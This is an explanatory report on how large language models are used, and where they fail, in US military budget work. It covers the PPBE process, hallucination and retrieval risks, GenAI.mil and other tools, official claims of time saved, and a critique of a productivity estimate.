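# Large language models in military budgeting: uses, failures and oversight

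## How a military budget is built, and which steps a language model can do

Large language models (LLMs, or "models" for short) are computer systems that are trained on large amounts of text and produce answers by predicting likely words. Armed forces have begun to use them in budget staff work to look up rules, summarise programs, draft justifications for funding requests and write the reports that legislatures demand. Most of the evidence comes from the US Defense Department, because it has the largest budget of any military and publishes a good deal about how it prepares that budget. The department has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. Officials used both names in the Department of War's *Honorable Jay Hurst and Lt. Gen. Steven Whitney Hold Press Briefing* in April 2026, where they presented a request of $1.5 trillion for fiscal year 2027.

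Congress funds the military through several bills. The main one covers about $1.07 trillion, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, and excludes military construction, family housing and nuclear weapons, which other bills fund. The totals combine thousands of separate lines, each with a dollar figure and a written justification. Staff officers and civilian analysts write those lines, check them and answer questions about them.

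### From a stated need to a signed contract

The Department of Defense decides what to request in its budget through Planning, Programming, Budgeting and Execution (PPBE), a yearly process that the Deputy Secretary of Defense manages. Robert McNamara introduced its first version in 1961. McGarry (2022) recounts in *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* that he did so partly to get more control over budgets the services had previously drawn up more freely.

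Suppose, as an invented example, that the Air Force wants to upgrade an ageing ground radar at $40 million a year for five years, or $200 million in all, starting in fiscal 2029 (which begins in October 2028). The Department of the Air Force asked for $338.8 billion for 2027, including $0.4 billion to buy a new three-dimensional long-range radar. The upgrade would take about one dollar in every 8,500 of a yearly request that size, so very few senior people would ever look at it closely.

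Planning starts more than two years before the money arrives, which for this radar means early 2026. Air-base commanders report that the old radar loses track of small drones against the ground. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, advised by the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, turns national strategy into the Defense Planning Guidance, which sets out where the services should invest and where they should pull back. Until recently, a joint process also validated each service's stated needs. The Department of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) abolished that process and left the services to set their own requirements. The same memo created a board that can recommend starting or ending programs in each budget cycle. *Pentagon begins sweeping overhaul of joint requirements process* (Bertuca, 2026) reported that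 the replacement was formally in place by January 2026. The Air Force can therefore set the radar requirement itself.

The radar upgrade gets a price in the programming phase, which is also where it mainly competes with everything else the Air Force wants. The Army War College's *Department of Defense Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Process* (2022) describes this phase as grouping capabilities into sets and allocating five years of resources among them. Air Force programmers enter the upgrade in the service's program objective memorandum (POM), its five-year funding proposal, at $40 million a year from 2029 to 2033. The POM must also describe the risk in anything it underfunds. The Pentagon's Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation then reviews the POM. Its analysts might question the price or ask whether new software on the old radar would be enough. Once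 the Secretary or Deputy Secretary has ruled on the disputes, the figures go into the Future Years Defense Program, a classified database of forces, people and money.

Budgeting covers only the first year. The Air Force submits a budget estimate for 2029, and the comptroller, whose office runs the Pentagon's budget and accounts, asks whether the service could spend $40 million on this radar in that year. The White House Office of Management and Budget issues guidance and works with the Pentagon on late changes. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), the finished budget goes to the White House in December, and the President's request usually goes to Congress in February. The 2027 request was late and was presented in April.

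The line's figures and a written explanation of them then go into a justification book, which defends each line of spending to Congress. For research and development, according to *RDT&E Programs Budget Exhibit* on the reference site AcqNotes, an R-1 exhibit lists the amounts, an R-2 describes each program element (a numbered unit that groups related spending), and an R-2a describes a single project inside an element. An older edition of the Department of Defense's *DoD Financial Management Regulation* requires a separate element for every major new system. A $40 million upgrade would more likely be one project among several, so its figure would appear on an R-2a, while the R-1 would show only the element's total, say $310 million. The figures have to reconcile across exhibits. The books are also awkward to use because each service and agency submits its own, and only as PDF files, as Buettner,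 Ramirez-Marquez and Antón (2024) noted in *ChatGPT Budget Justification Book Program Element Summarization*.

Congress then reviews the request and can change it. Two armed services committees write the bill that authorises programs, and two appropriations committees write the bills that provide the money. *How Congress is reshaping the administration's FY27 budget* (McDougall, 2026) reports that three of the four had marked up the 2027 request by August 2026. A committee might decide that the radar contractor cannot use more than $30 million by the end of the year and cut the line to that amount. The committee votes only on the 2029 money and may not see the other $160 million. Defense Daily's *Official* reports that in March 2026 the acting comptroller did not commit to including a five-year projection in the 2027 request.

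A late budget can hurt a new program more than a sceptical committee can. When Congress misses its deadline, it passes a continuing resolution, which continues funding at roughly the previous level. The Commission on PPBE Reform's *Final Report* (2024) notes that these resolutions generally forbid new starts. According to the Senate committee, fiscal 2025 was the first full year the US military spent under one. The radar upgrade would have had to wait if it counted as a new start.

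Execution is the spending itself. The Air Force signs a contract, which obligates the money, and pays as the work gets done, while officials compare results with plans. The Pentagon must notify Congress or get its prior approval to move funds between programs, which is called reprogramming. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023 the Pentagon asked to begin 61 new programs this way, and all four committees approved 43 in full, according to the Department of Defense's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform Implementation Report* (2025). The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 aims to let program leaders move more money without asking.

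These phases overlap. McGarry notes that in June 2022 officials were spending 2022 money, tracking the 2023 bills, programming and budgeting for 2024, and planning for 2025. Anyone who asks for "the radar figure" therefore has to specify which year's cycle and which document they mean.

The reform commission wanted to replace PPBE, the Pentagon's budgeting process, with a simpler system. The Pentagon instead adopted 26 changes for completion by 2028, including a restructuring of the justification books. In 2026, the comptroller's page on the Department of War's *Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE) Reform* still treated PPBE as the current process.

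Every defence ministry has to turn needs into priced plans and get money released, but countries differ in how much the legislature sees and can change. Britain's Ministry of Defence negotiates a settlement covering several years with the Treasury, and Parliament in practice approves the resulting estimates unchanged. France passes a multi-year military programming law and then votes the money annually. In Germany, the Bundestag's budget committee has for decades examined individual procurement contracts above €25 million. China publishes little beyond a headline figure. The United States is unusual in producing thousands of pages of justification books for a legislature that rewrites the request line by line, and these books create an unusual amount of drafting and searching. Findings about American budget staff apply better to other countries' internal work of pricing and ranking than to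 their dealings with parliament.

### How a model produces text

A model is at bottom a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, software feeds it stretches of text and shifts those numbers so that whatever really came next becomes more probable. The unit is the token, a word or a fragment of one; a dollar figure often takes several. To write, the model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, the software picks one and appends it, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole answer made of tokens w₁ to wₙ is a product:

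P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A language model generates text one token at a time, based on how probable each token is given the text before it, and that probability doesn't measure truth. Developers train models further on graded answers, which makes them follow instructions and give many more correct answers, and recent models also work through intermediate steps before they answer. But they still generate text the same way. Asked what a radar upgrade will cost, a model without access to the budget documents may answer "$45 million" because many sentences about radar upgrades contain a number of about that size. The result is a hallucination, a statement that reads as fact but has no basis in the model's sources. Budget lines are prone to this because the true figure for a small program appears in very few places, changes every year, and looks like thousands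 of others.

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds relevant passages in a document store and the model then answers from them. In a common design, the software splits the justification books into passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts the question in the same way, finds the passages whose lists are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model with the question. A good system also shows the analyst the source page so that they can check the answer.

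That helps a great deal, but only if the search returns the right passage intact. It may fetch last year's description of the radar, which will be nearly identical to this year's except for the numbers. Tables can also be garbled when software extracts their text. In the Air Force's 2027 budget slides, one row gives operating funds for two years, with a total and two parts for each year. Text-extraction software can turn those six figures into the string "92.06.185.976.75.671.1". The string doesn't show where each number ends or which column it belongs to, so a model working from it may get the figures wrong.

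An agent is a model set up to carry out a task of several steps, often with access to files and software. A controlling program passes the model's output to a tool, returns the result to the model and repeats the process. An agent asked for the history of the radar line might search the comptroller's website, download five years of budget books, copy out the figures, total them in a spreadsheet and draft a page. The spreadsheet makes the arithmetic more reliable because it calculates the total, whereas a model on its own predicts it. But if the agent copied a figure from the wrong year, the total will be wrong even though the page looks tidy. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with permission to edit files can also alter the budget record.

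### How much judgement each task hands over

Defense Department staff can use commercial models through GenAI.mil, a portal the department opened in December 2025. The risk depends more on the task than on the model. The tasks below are ordered by how easily a person can check the answer, from those that take a glance to those with no answer to look up. This order is a way to sort the work, and nobody has measured how much harder each task is to check than the one before it.

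| Task | On the radar line | What the person leaves to the model | What it can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule | Which exhibit does this project need? | Where to look | Wording |
| Summarising | Reduce the R-2a to half a page | What to leave out | Wording |
| Extracting figures | List the amounts for 2029 to 2033 | Which number fits the question | Money, if the figure enters a budget document |
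| Drafting a justification | Explain why the Air Force needs $40 million | Which reasons to give | Wording first, then money if Congress relies on it |
| Answering a data request | Tell a committee why spending is behind plan | What Congress learns | Wording first, then money if Congress relies on it |
| Comparing programs | Set the radar against a drone-detection project | What counts as better | Money |
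| Recommending a cut | Find $40 million in air defence | Which program loses | Money |

Finding a rule is the safest use of a language model because the analyst can read the rule itself. The edition still matters, because superseded versions remain online where a search tool can find them. The Department of Defense lists its current chapter on procurement justifications as dating from November 2017 and the one on research from September 2022.

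Summarizing a budget document doesn't change the budget, but the summary can mislead someone who reads it instead of the original. If the R-2a warns that the schedule depends on a chip nobody has made yet, and a half-page summary omits the warning, the reader can miss that risk even though every sentence in the summary is correct.

When a language model extracts figures from budget documents, the right answer can depend on how the question is worded. For the F-35 fighter in 2027, the Air Force's slides show requests of $7.4 billion for procurement, $2.1 billion for research and development and $0.2 billion for construction. A model asked how much the service requested for the F-35 could return any one of these figures and may still be wrong. The slides also give the service's enacted 2026 research total as $45.3 billion in one table and $45.1 billion in another, under a note that figures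 may not add because of rounding, so an analyst has to know which to use. How often models get such figures right needs testing, and accuracy matters most when someone pastes the number into a POM or an exhibit.

By the time a justification is drafted, the dollar figure is fixed, but the wording can still affect whether Congress funds the request. Committee staff use the books to decide whether $40 million is reasonable, and a persuasive paragraph about drones that rests on no test report may save a budget line that an accurate one would have lost. Some words also have legal force. Whether the upgrade is a "new start" or a continuation of existing work can decide if it may begin under a continuing resolution, so a model that changes "new capability" to "continued improvement" has changed the substance of the request. Answers to data requests carry the same risk, but here a committee has asked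 a specific question and will take the reply as the department's official account.

Comparing projects requires judgment, because no document records whether a radar is worth more than a drone-detection project. Someone has to weigh range against cost, and a threat today against a threat in 2033. If the staff officer doesn't supply those weights, the model's answer will still reflect some, drawn from its training and the wording of the question. An analyst who checks only the facts in that answer hasn't checked the ranking, which also depends on the weights.

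Recommending a cut goes one step beyond ranking programs, because it proposes an action. Formally, a person always decides, whether in the Air Force's programming office, the cost-assessment office or a meeting with the Deputy Secretary. But nobody in that meeting reads every line of a $338.8 billion request. If a model has drawn up the list of ten programs that could give up $40 million, the officials will argue about those ten, and whether the radar loses money may depend on whether the model listed it.

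## What defence ministries have put to use, 2018 to 2026

The public record shows language models helping staff find documents, answer questions and draft text, mostly in general office work that includes some budget work. No public evidence yet shows a model drawing up a list of programs for the Pentagon to cut. Some uses are documented, meaning that an official paper or an outside study describes the tool and what it does. Others are claimed, meaning that an official or a vendor reports a result that nobody outside has checked. A few are inferred from who has access to a tool and what it can do.

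### Searching rules and budget data

The oldest tool, GAMECHANGER, is a search engine for the laws, orders, directives and service policies that govern the Defense Department. It does not generate text. The think tank Brookings has documented its history. Jacqueline Tame, a department employee, had watched work stall because staff couldn't find or reconcile their own rules. In late 2018 she proposed a policy tool to Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. The contractor Booz Allen took over development in early 2020, and the tool went live that May. It cost between $8 million and $15 million from 2019 to 2024.

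Tame wanted a decision aid that would take an officer's description of a mission and work out which actions the rules allowed. After she moved to a bigger job in 2019, the team settled for something simpler. One program scans the policy documents and another indexes their contents. The search page ranks documents against the user's terms and shows which other documents each one cites. An analyst who wants to know which exhibit the radar project needs gets the regulation and has to read it, whereas a text generator would write an answer. Because GAMECHANGER only retrieves existing documents, it can't make up a rule, though it can miss one. Its collection is large, drawing on 53 internal sources, but Brookings called it incomplete.

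GAMECHANGER runs inside Advana, a data platform that the department first built so that the comptroller could track its finances. Gregory Little, then deputy comptroller, said in 2022 that he was "most excited about applying GAMECHANGER" to budget exhibits, according to The Intercept's *Pentagon's Budget Is So Bloated That It Needs an AI Program*. Brookings found that developers later adapted the code to search contract and budget documents. Budget search is therefore a documented use, but neither source reports how many budget analysts rely on the tool or what they look up. The two sources also disagree about who took it over. The Intercept reported that the AI center passed it to the comptroller on completion, while Brookings reported that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took it over in summer 2022 along with the center's other programs.

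The user counts also conflict. Brookings reports that unique users grew from roughly 20 in 2022 to 21,000 in 2025, while The Intercept cites a Defense Intelligence Agency figure of more than 6,000 users and 100,000 queries shortly after release. The development team added its own usage-tracking software, so the figure of 20 may only reflect the start of a new count. Neither source explains the gap.

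Claims about time saved are even less well supported. One policy manager told Brookings that checking a policy's references might take three hours by hand and probably 10 minutes with GAMECHANGER. A member of the development team estimated that reviewing a policy takes about 1,400 hours in total, because more than 50 organisations review it and each review takes seven hours. But 50 reviews of seven hours add up to 350 hours, and a total of 1,400 would require 200 reviewers. The team member then multiplied the 1,400 hours by 12 policies a month to reach 16,800 hours of "opportunity to save".

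The next step was to let staff ask for budget data in plain English. In August 2023 the Deputy Secretary of Defense set up Task Force Lima, a group inside the CDAO, to evaluate generative AI and recommend uses for it. *Use Cases for Large Language Models (LLMs)*, by a data team in the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition & Sustainment, proposes five uses. The team also built a trial version of one of them.

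Most acquisition data sits in databases that people query in a language called SQL. The team wrote a template for a plain-language request for a program's latest budget data in a given spending category, and a matching template for the SQL query. Software filled both with different program names to produce pairs of requests and correct queries. The team then trained a copy of Google's T5, chosen for its strength in translation, on those pairs. The model turns a new request into a query, the database runs it, and the user sees the result.

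This is a sensible design for budget figures because the number comes from the database. If the database lists the radar at $40 million, the model can't change that to $45 million. But the model can still write the wrong query. The sample query contains a setting that appears to exclude then-year dollars, which include expected inflation and are normally used in budget requests. With inflation at 2 per cent, the query would return the radar's $40 million for 2029 as about $38 million in 2026 dollars. Both figures would be correct, but only the $40 million would match the justification book, and someone who typed a plain question wouldn't see which kind of dollars the query used.

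The only quality measure in the slides is a cross-entropy loss of 0.088, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct next token. This corresponds to a typical p of e^(−0.088), or about 0.92 per token, and one wrong token can change the year or the program. A budget office would want to know how many complete queries fetched the right data on requests the model hadn't seen in training, but the slides contain no such test.

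The other proposals called for more judgement. One was a tool to draft first replies to senior executives and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. Another would produce requirements documents to an "80% solution", including a weapon's minimum and desired performance, which largely determine its price. A third would report on how contractors' systems perform in a war, partly to show the value of the department's investments. A tool with that purpose would justify spending more than evaluate it. The slides document a proof of concept and a set of plans, but they don't establish that any of the five went into regular use.

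Task Force Lima finished in December 2024. CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* found widespread opportunities for administrative use but listed hallucinations, unexplainable output and limited testing methods among the technology's problems. It advised leaders to use generative AI only where it is well suited and to put test teams inside pilot projects. It also recommended expanding the military's own chatbots quickly, so that staff would stop typing official material into commercial ones.

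### From experimental chatbots to GenAI.mil

The Air Force ran the largest of those chatbots, NIPRGPT. The service's research laboratory released it in 2024 as an experiment on the department's unclassified network. More than 700,000 people across the department had used it, according to a spokesperson cited in DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*. The Army's chatbot, CamoGPT, appeared in spring 2024 and had 75,000 users, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence*.

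The Army also bought a workspace from Ask Sage, a company founded by a former Air Force software chief, under a five-year contract that ExecutiveBiz put at $49 million. The workspace offered models from several vendors inside the Army's cloud. ExecutiveGov (2025) reported that the Army planned to extend it to classified networks by the end of May 2025. A month later the CDAO paid another $10 million to open it to the Joint Staff, the combatant commands and the Office of the Secretary of Defense, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon AI office, Army award Ask Sage $10M for GenAI expansion* (2025). The Office of the Secretary of Defense includes the comptroller and the cost-assessment staff who review each service's POM. This suggests that budget reviewers were in line for access, and a classified version could in principle hold data from the Future Years Defense Program. It isn't publicly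 known whether anyone used the workspace for budget work.

In December 2025 the department put most of its effort into a single portal. GenAI.mil opened on 9 December with Google's Gemini for Government as its only model. The Air Force then closed NIPRGPT on 31 December, months earlier than planned. Users had three weeks to move their work, and DefenseScoop reported that they got no export tool and would lose their chat histories. The Air Force held that official products should already be in official files. Those files would include a finished budget memo, but not the chat that produced it unless the author had saved it.

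The War Department (2025) certified the tools on GenAI.mil at Impact Level 5, which allows them to handle controlled unclassified information, material that isn't secret but that the government restricts. An unclassified draft of the radar's R-2a could therefore go into the portal, but the classified five-year database could not.

The launch statement also described two ways of tying answers to sources, retrieval-augmented generation and web grounding. In web grounding, Gemini runs a Google search and bases its answer on the results. The department claimed that this "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations" but gave no test results. Web grounding probably helps more with public rules than with an unfinished budget. The radar's draft figure for 2029 isn't on the web, so a search would return an older figure or nothing useful, and the analyst would need to upload the draft.

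The tool reminds users to double-check everything it produces, according to Joint Base San Antonio, an Air Force-run base in Texas. Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, told all staff to start using it immediately and to use it daily. He followed up in January 2026 with a memorandum calling for an "AI-first" force, according to Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus*.

Officials have since reported rapid growth in the number of GenAI.mil users. Jacob Glassman, a deputy assistant secretary in the research and engineering office, put it at more than 1.2 million in April 2026 (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon uses GenAI.mil to create 100K agents*, 2026). His superior Emil Michael, the under secretary who serves as the department's technology chief, gave a higher figure at an event in June (Hudson Institute, *Winning the Innovation Competition*, 2026). *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new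 model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gives the latest count.

| Period or date | Number | What the number describes | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 to 2025 | Over 700,000 | People who used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot | DefenseScoop |
| December 2025, before GenAI.mil | 80,000 | "Users" of AI in the department | Hudson Institute |
| 23 April 2026 | Over 1.2 million | "Discrete users" of GenAI.mil | DefenseScoop |
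| 12 June 2026 | 1.5 million | People "using AI every day" | Hudson Institute |
| 2 July 2026 | Almost 1.7 million | Users of GenAI.mil | Kelley |

The first two numbers don't fit together. The 1,775 per cent increase in the headline of Rogelberg (2026), *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, is measured from Michael's baseline of 80,000. But 1.5 million is only a little more than double the 700,000 people who had tried NIPRGPT. Michael may have meant regular users, or only users of certain products, but he didn't define the term.

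The word "user" is ambiguous in the later figures too. "Discrete users" most likely means people who have logged in at least once, so someone who tried the portal in December and never returned counts the same as someone who drafts in it all day. Michael's "every day" figure falls between two of these running totals, so he was probably citing a running total as well. If so, the number of daily users is lower, and nobody has published it.

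Glassman also said that staff had built 100,000 agents in two weeks, so building one is evidently easy and staff were keen to try. The agents would matter a good deal for budget records if many of them had permission to edit files, but he gave no breakdown. Some may be saved instructions for a routine form, and others may have run only once.

On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models to the portal, both cleared to Impact Level 5 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The ChatGPT version supports unclassified work on planning, policy, logistics and administration. It lets staff upload files, group them into projects and build custom versions for repeated tasks. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, but the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk after it insisted on contract terms barring Claude's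 use for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons. A federal judge ruled that designation illegal in late August.

Now that GenAI.mil offers more models, describing budget text as "drafted in GenAI.mil" no longer identifies which model wrote it. Before the others were added, the phrase almost certainly meant Gemini. Two analysts can now put the same question about the same radar to different models and get different paragraphs.

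### Reports to Congress in five hours

The best-known claim about time saved concerns the reports that Congress requires from the department. At the Hudson Institute on 12 June 2026, Michael described how staff had discovered uses for GenAI.mil, starting with job descriptions. He then spoke as if he were an employee who has to report to Congress every year. The employee loads "all the papers" into the model and has it draft the report in five hours, instead of the 200 hours of staff time it would otherwise take.

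Michael didn't name a report or an office, or explain how anyone had counted the hours. He may have been describing a real case or giving an illustration. Either way, the figure is an official's claim about one report and can't be used as an average for the department.

Dan Patt, the interviewer, next asked about hallucinations and whether staff stay engaged when they hand work to a model. Michael answered that "there's risks in everything" but said, "I think we're okay." He said that 50,000 people had signed up for an hour of training with Google and others were waiting, that the policies were clear, and that the tools had guardrails like those in consumer products. He compared the risks to those of a web browser, which staff can also misuse and the department also governs by policy.

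He did not mention anyone checking a draft's figures against its sources. Someone may still do so, since a report to Congress normally passes through several offices before an official signs it. But training on how to use a tool and rules on what staff may type into it don't address whether a particular number is right. The 50,000 trainees are also only about 3 per cent of the 1.5 million users Michael had just claimed. And the browser comparison leaves out the fact that a model writes new text instead of showing the analyst a page that someone else wrote.

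Glassman had told a similar story in April, about an actual report. A team had to write it for Congress with fewer people available. Glassman wasn't willing to tell Congress there would be no report, so he told the team to use GenAI.mil and do the best they could. About a week later they told him it was "the best report we've written in the past five years", according to DefenseScoop. He didn't identify the report, the praise came from the team that produced it, and nobody has published a comparison with the earlier versions. It may well have been better. Models are good at writing readable prose, and a short-staffed team that has been reusing last year's text could easily improve on it with a model's help. The story doesn't cover whether the figures were also more accurate.

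Glassman doubted that the gains would ever show up in "cold, hard metrics", and he compared measuring them to measuring what offices gained when they replaced typewriters with word processors. The comparison is fair for the department as a whole but less convincing for a single report, where somebody could log the hours and count the errors.

Rogelberg cites GAO figures showing that the number of reports Congress required from the department rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020. If each of the 1,400 took 200 hours and a model cut that to five, the department would save 273,000 hours a year, or about 130 full-time jobs. That estimate is almost certainly too high, because many reports are short, and even 130 jobs would be a small saving for an organisation of 3.5 million people. The effect on Congress could be larger, since committee staff use the reports to decide what to fund and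 what to question. Rogelberg judged the quality of the AI-assisted work unproven, and the Pentagon did not answer her request for comment.

### Inside the budget process

There is less evidence from the budget process itself, and some of it concerns other software. In 2025 Lt. Gen. Karl Gingrich, whose office builds the Army's five-year plan (the POM), said that the Army had automated that work. ExecutiveGov reported that the tools he named were Power Query, an Excel add-in that collects and cleans data, and Power BI, which produces charts and dashboards. Neither is a language model, but they let his staff try out different versions of the plan without changing the official figures.

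Gingrich did describe a language model one step earlier in the process, where the Army was in the early stages of using one to write requirements documents and, where necessary, to reconcile new requirements with existing ones. For the radar, such a document might set how small a drone it has to detect and at what range, and programmers would later estimate the cost of meeting that requirement. A separate Army pilot, announced in the U.S. Army's *Army launches pilot to explore generative AI for acquisition activities*, tried generative AI in the offices that buy equipment.

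In 2026, Jules Hurst, the nominee for Defense Department comptroller, answered written questions from senators in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Advance Policy Questions for Jules W. Hurst III*. He pointed to $350 million that Congress had provided for AI and automation to speed up the department's financial audit by reconciling records and retrieving evidence. He also said that the Defense Contract Audit Agency, which checks contractors' costs, was using generative AI and had built several AI tools for routine tasks. These are an official's claims, and they concern auditing money rather than deciding where it goes.

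The senators asked whether the department had an automated way to model resources and help with budget trade-offs, and whether it could link this to longer-term planning. Hurst replied that he had started a review of financial data standards, which would "ultimately" connect spending records to programming and budgeting. He mentioned no working tool that makes or recommends trade-offs, and said elsewhere that the department was still rebuilding its capacity for this kind of analysis. None of his answers named a language model that builds a POM, reviews a budget estimate or writes a justification book. A nominee has good reason to mention a success, so the omission suggests that the comptroller had nothing mature to show, though it doesn't rule out small trials or classified work.

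One documented use close to the budget figures is a generative AI help desk for people who work in the General Fund Enterprise Business System, which manages the Army's budget and supply chain. *CECOM ASIC Accelerates Help Desk Support via GenAI Integration* (Deegan, 2026) described the help desk in June 2026. It explains how to use the system. A wrong answer about which screen to open could lead someone to make a bad entry, but the model has no role in deciding how much any program gets.

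Unofficial use is surely wider than this, although that is an inference. Hurst put the department's financial management workforce at about 50,400. If those people have taken up GenAI.mil at the same rate as other employees, roughly 24,000 of them had logged in by July 2026. The number could be higher, because they work at desks and many other employees don't. The fiscal 2028 request, which the department is preparing in autumn 2026, is also the first for which budget staff have had the portal during most of the work. Some of them have very likely pasted in a program description and asked for a shorter one. Buettner and colleagues had already shown, in an experiment with ChatGPT on published budget books, that this task is easy to set up.

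None of this is evidence that a model has set priorities, but such use could be hard to detect from outside. For example, an analyst could ask a model for five possible cuts and write up three of them in a memo that looks like any other.

All the evidence above comes from the United States. It doesn't show whether budget staff in Britain, Australia, Canada, China or NATO's own offices use models in the same way, or how well the budgeting products that contractors sell to defence ministries perform. It applies best elsewhere to tasks that any ministry has, such as finding a rule or shortening a program description, and least to the reports for Congress, because few other legislatures demand anything like 1,400 of them.

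## Three views on using language models in budget work

Few people have argued in public about using language models in defence budgeting. Most of the relevant arguments come from writing about military planning, procurement or office work, so applying them to budgets takes some inference. Nearly everyone would let an analyst use a model to look up a rule. They disagree about how much more a model should do, from summarising to drafting to recommending cuts, and about how much checking its work needs.

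### Adopt widely

The Pentagon's leaders hold this view. The best-known figure behind it is Emil Michael's claim that a 200-hour report now takes five hours. Jacob Glassman was calling GenAI.mil "game-changing" a month after it opened, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon's Generative AI Push Is Game-Changing, Official Says* (2026). Two former defence officials, Plumb and Horowitz (2025), made a more careful case in *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, arguing that the department's real problem is promising pilots that never spread. They said it doesn't have to choose between fast adoption and responsible use, because it already has rules on human oversight and accountability. They also warned that a shrinking workforce could leave the Pentagon with too few people to keep working as it does now and without the tools to change. They didn't discuss budgets.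 Their examples were military operations centres and procurement, where they expected AI to produce contracts in hours instead of weeks, though they gave no measurements to support this.

The evidence that staffs are overloaded comes from defence budgeting itself. Drawing on more than 400 interviews over two years, the Commission on PPBE Reform found that the main analytic offices serving the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Staff lacked the capacity, tools, training and time to support so many high-stakes decisions. As a result, big disputes reached senior leaders late, when fewer options remained, and staff had to rush the steps that followed. The Department of Defense's *Implementation Plan for the Recommendations from the Commission on PPBE Reform* (2024) includes actions to improve the recruiting and retention of budget staff and to provide better analytic tools to "reduce workload".

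In the radar example, the cost analyst may have one afternoon to examine whether new software would fix the old radar. If a language model shortened and reformatted the program descriptions, the analyst might have two days. The commission found a shortage of analysis, but faster writing relieves it only if managers give the saved hours to analysis, and they could just as easily ask for more documents.

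Supporters also point out that much budget text is routine. The radar's second-year justification, for example, will mostly repeat the first. A sceptic can fairly ask why anyone should automate a page that adds so little, and the Department of Defense is reviewing the justification books to remove exhibits that no longer have value. Supporters reply that some exhibits exist because a law requires them or a committee likes them. The department can't drop those on its own, so for now its staff still have to produce them.

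Human drafts contain mistakes too. In Small Wars Journal's *GenAI.mil* (2026), Crispin Burke, a retired Army helicopter pilot, recalls that his first award for completing a posting arrived two years late, and that somebody had plainly written it for another officer and swapped in his name. His example concerns personnel paperwork, but anyone who updates last year's budget exhibit can make the same kind of mistake. Adopters can reasonably ask critics to compare a model's draft with the one a tired analyst would have written.

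That comparison has to cover the pattern of errors as well as their number. A hundred analysts working separately will make different mistakes. If they all use one model that tends to change "new capability" to "continued improvement", the same mistake could appear in a hundred exhibits. But once someone notices a shared mistake, staff can search for it and correct every copy.

The argument for adoption that should interest critics most is that language models could help Congress follow military spending. The Pentagon sorts the justification books first by service or agency and then by type of money. The Department of Defense conceded in its 2025 reform report that Congress, the public and industry can struggle to follow one program across several books, and that some large programs get less detail than small ones. Suppose a committee aide wants to know what the whole military plans to spend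 on detecting small drones. A radar project may be in an Air Force book, with similar projects in Army and Navy books under other names. A search for the word "drone" would miss a project called "low-altitude surveillance". A model can match passages by meaning, so it could gather the likely projects for the aide to check.

Researchers have built early versions of this. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center (2024) described a proof of concept for grouping related programs from different books into portfolios, and a model-based tool for understanding what a program element contains. In the center's ChatGPT experiment, Buettner and colleagues used only small samples of data.

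Better access may not be enough, though. In spring 2024 the Pentagon gave a small number of congressional staff access to SUNvana, a shared site with some of the department's spending data. Few of them used it, and the department started a study to find out why. The search argument also supports only part of the case for adoption, because Congress could run a search tool on the published books whether or not the Pentagon used a model to write them.

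### Where the 17 per cent comes from

Adopters can also cite *Generative AI Adoption in the US Military* (Stiles and Netessine, 2025), a report from the Mack Institute at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School. It estimates that generative AI could raise labour productivity across the active-duty and civilian workforce by as much as 17 per cent.

Stiles and Netessine based the estimate on studies of civilian occupations, not on measurements of anyone in the military. They sorted about 1.9 million service members and civilian employees into five groups, matched each group with a civilian occupation that other researchers had studied, and assumed that everyone in the group would gain as much as the people in that study. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

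| Military group | People | Civilians in the matching study | Assumed gain | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic office support | 132,220 | Call-centre workers | 14.0% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate office work | 69,612 | People doing mid-level writing tasks | 40.0% | 8.5% |
| Technical and specialised work | 26,322 | Programmers | 55.8% | 4.5% |
| Field operations | 824,666 | Physicians | 6.5% | 16.4% |
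| Administration and knowledge work | 849,046 | Consultants | 25.1% | 65.0% |

The overall gain G is an average weighted by headcount, where n is the number of people in a group and g is the group's assumed gain:

G = Σ(n × g) / Σn ≈ 17.2%

At 2,080 working hours per person per year, that comes to about 682 million extra hours of output.

Budget analysts presumably belong in the last group, so the closest figure for them is the 25.1 per cent from an experiment with management consultants. That experiment accounts for almost two-thirds of the total. It included a task that the researchers picked because it was beyond the model's abilities. On that task, consultants who used the model gave correct answers less often than those who did not. The 17 per cent figure includes the gain from the experiment but not this loss.

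The physicians' figure is even harder to justify as a gain in speed, because doctors in that study spent longer on each case when they used GPT-4. Stiles and Netessine acknowledged this but still counted 6.5 per cent as a gain, arguing that doctors would get faster with practice and that fewer errors would mean less rework. If the gain for field operations were zero, the overall estimate would fall to 14.4 per cent.

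The calculation also treats every working hour as if it resembled the task in the experiment. Budget analysts spend part of their time in meetings, on the phone to program offices and waiting for decisions. If only half of everyone's hours suited a model, the estimate would drop to 8.6 per cent.

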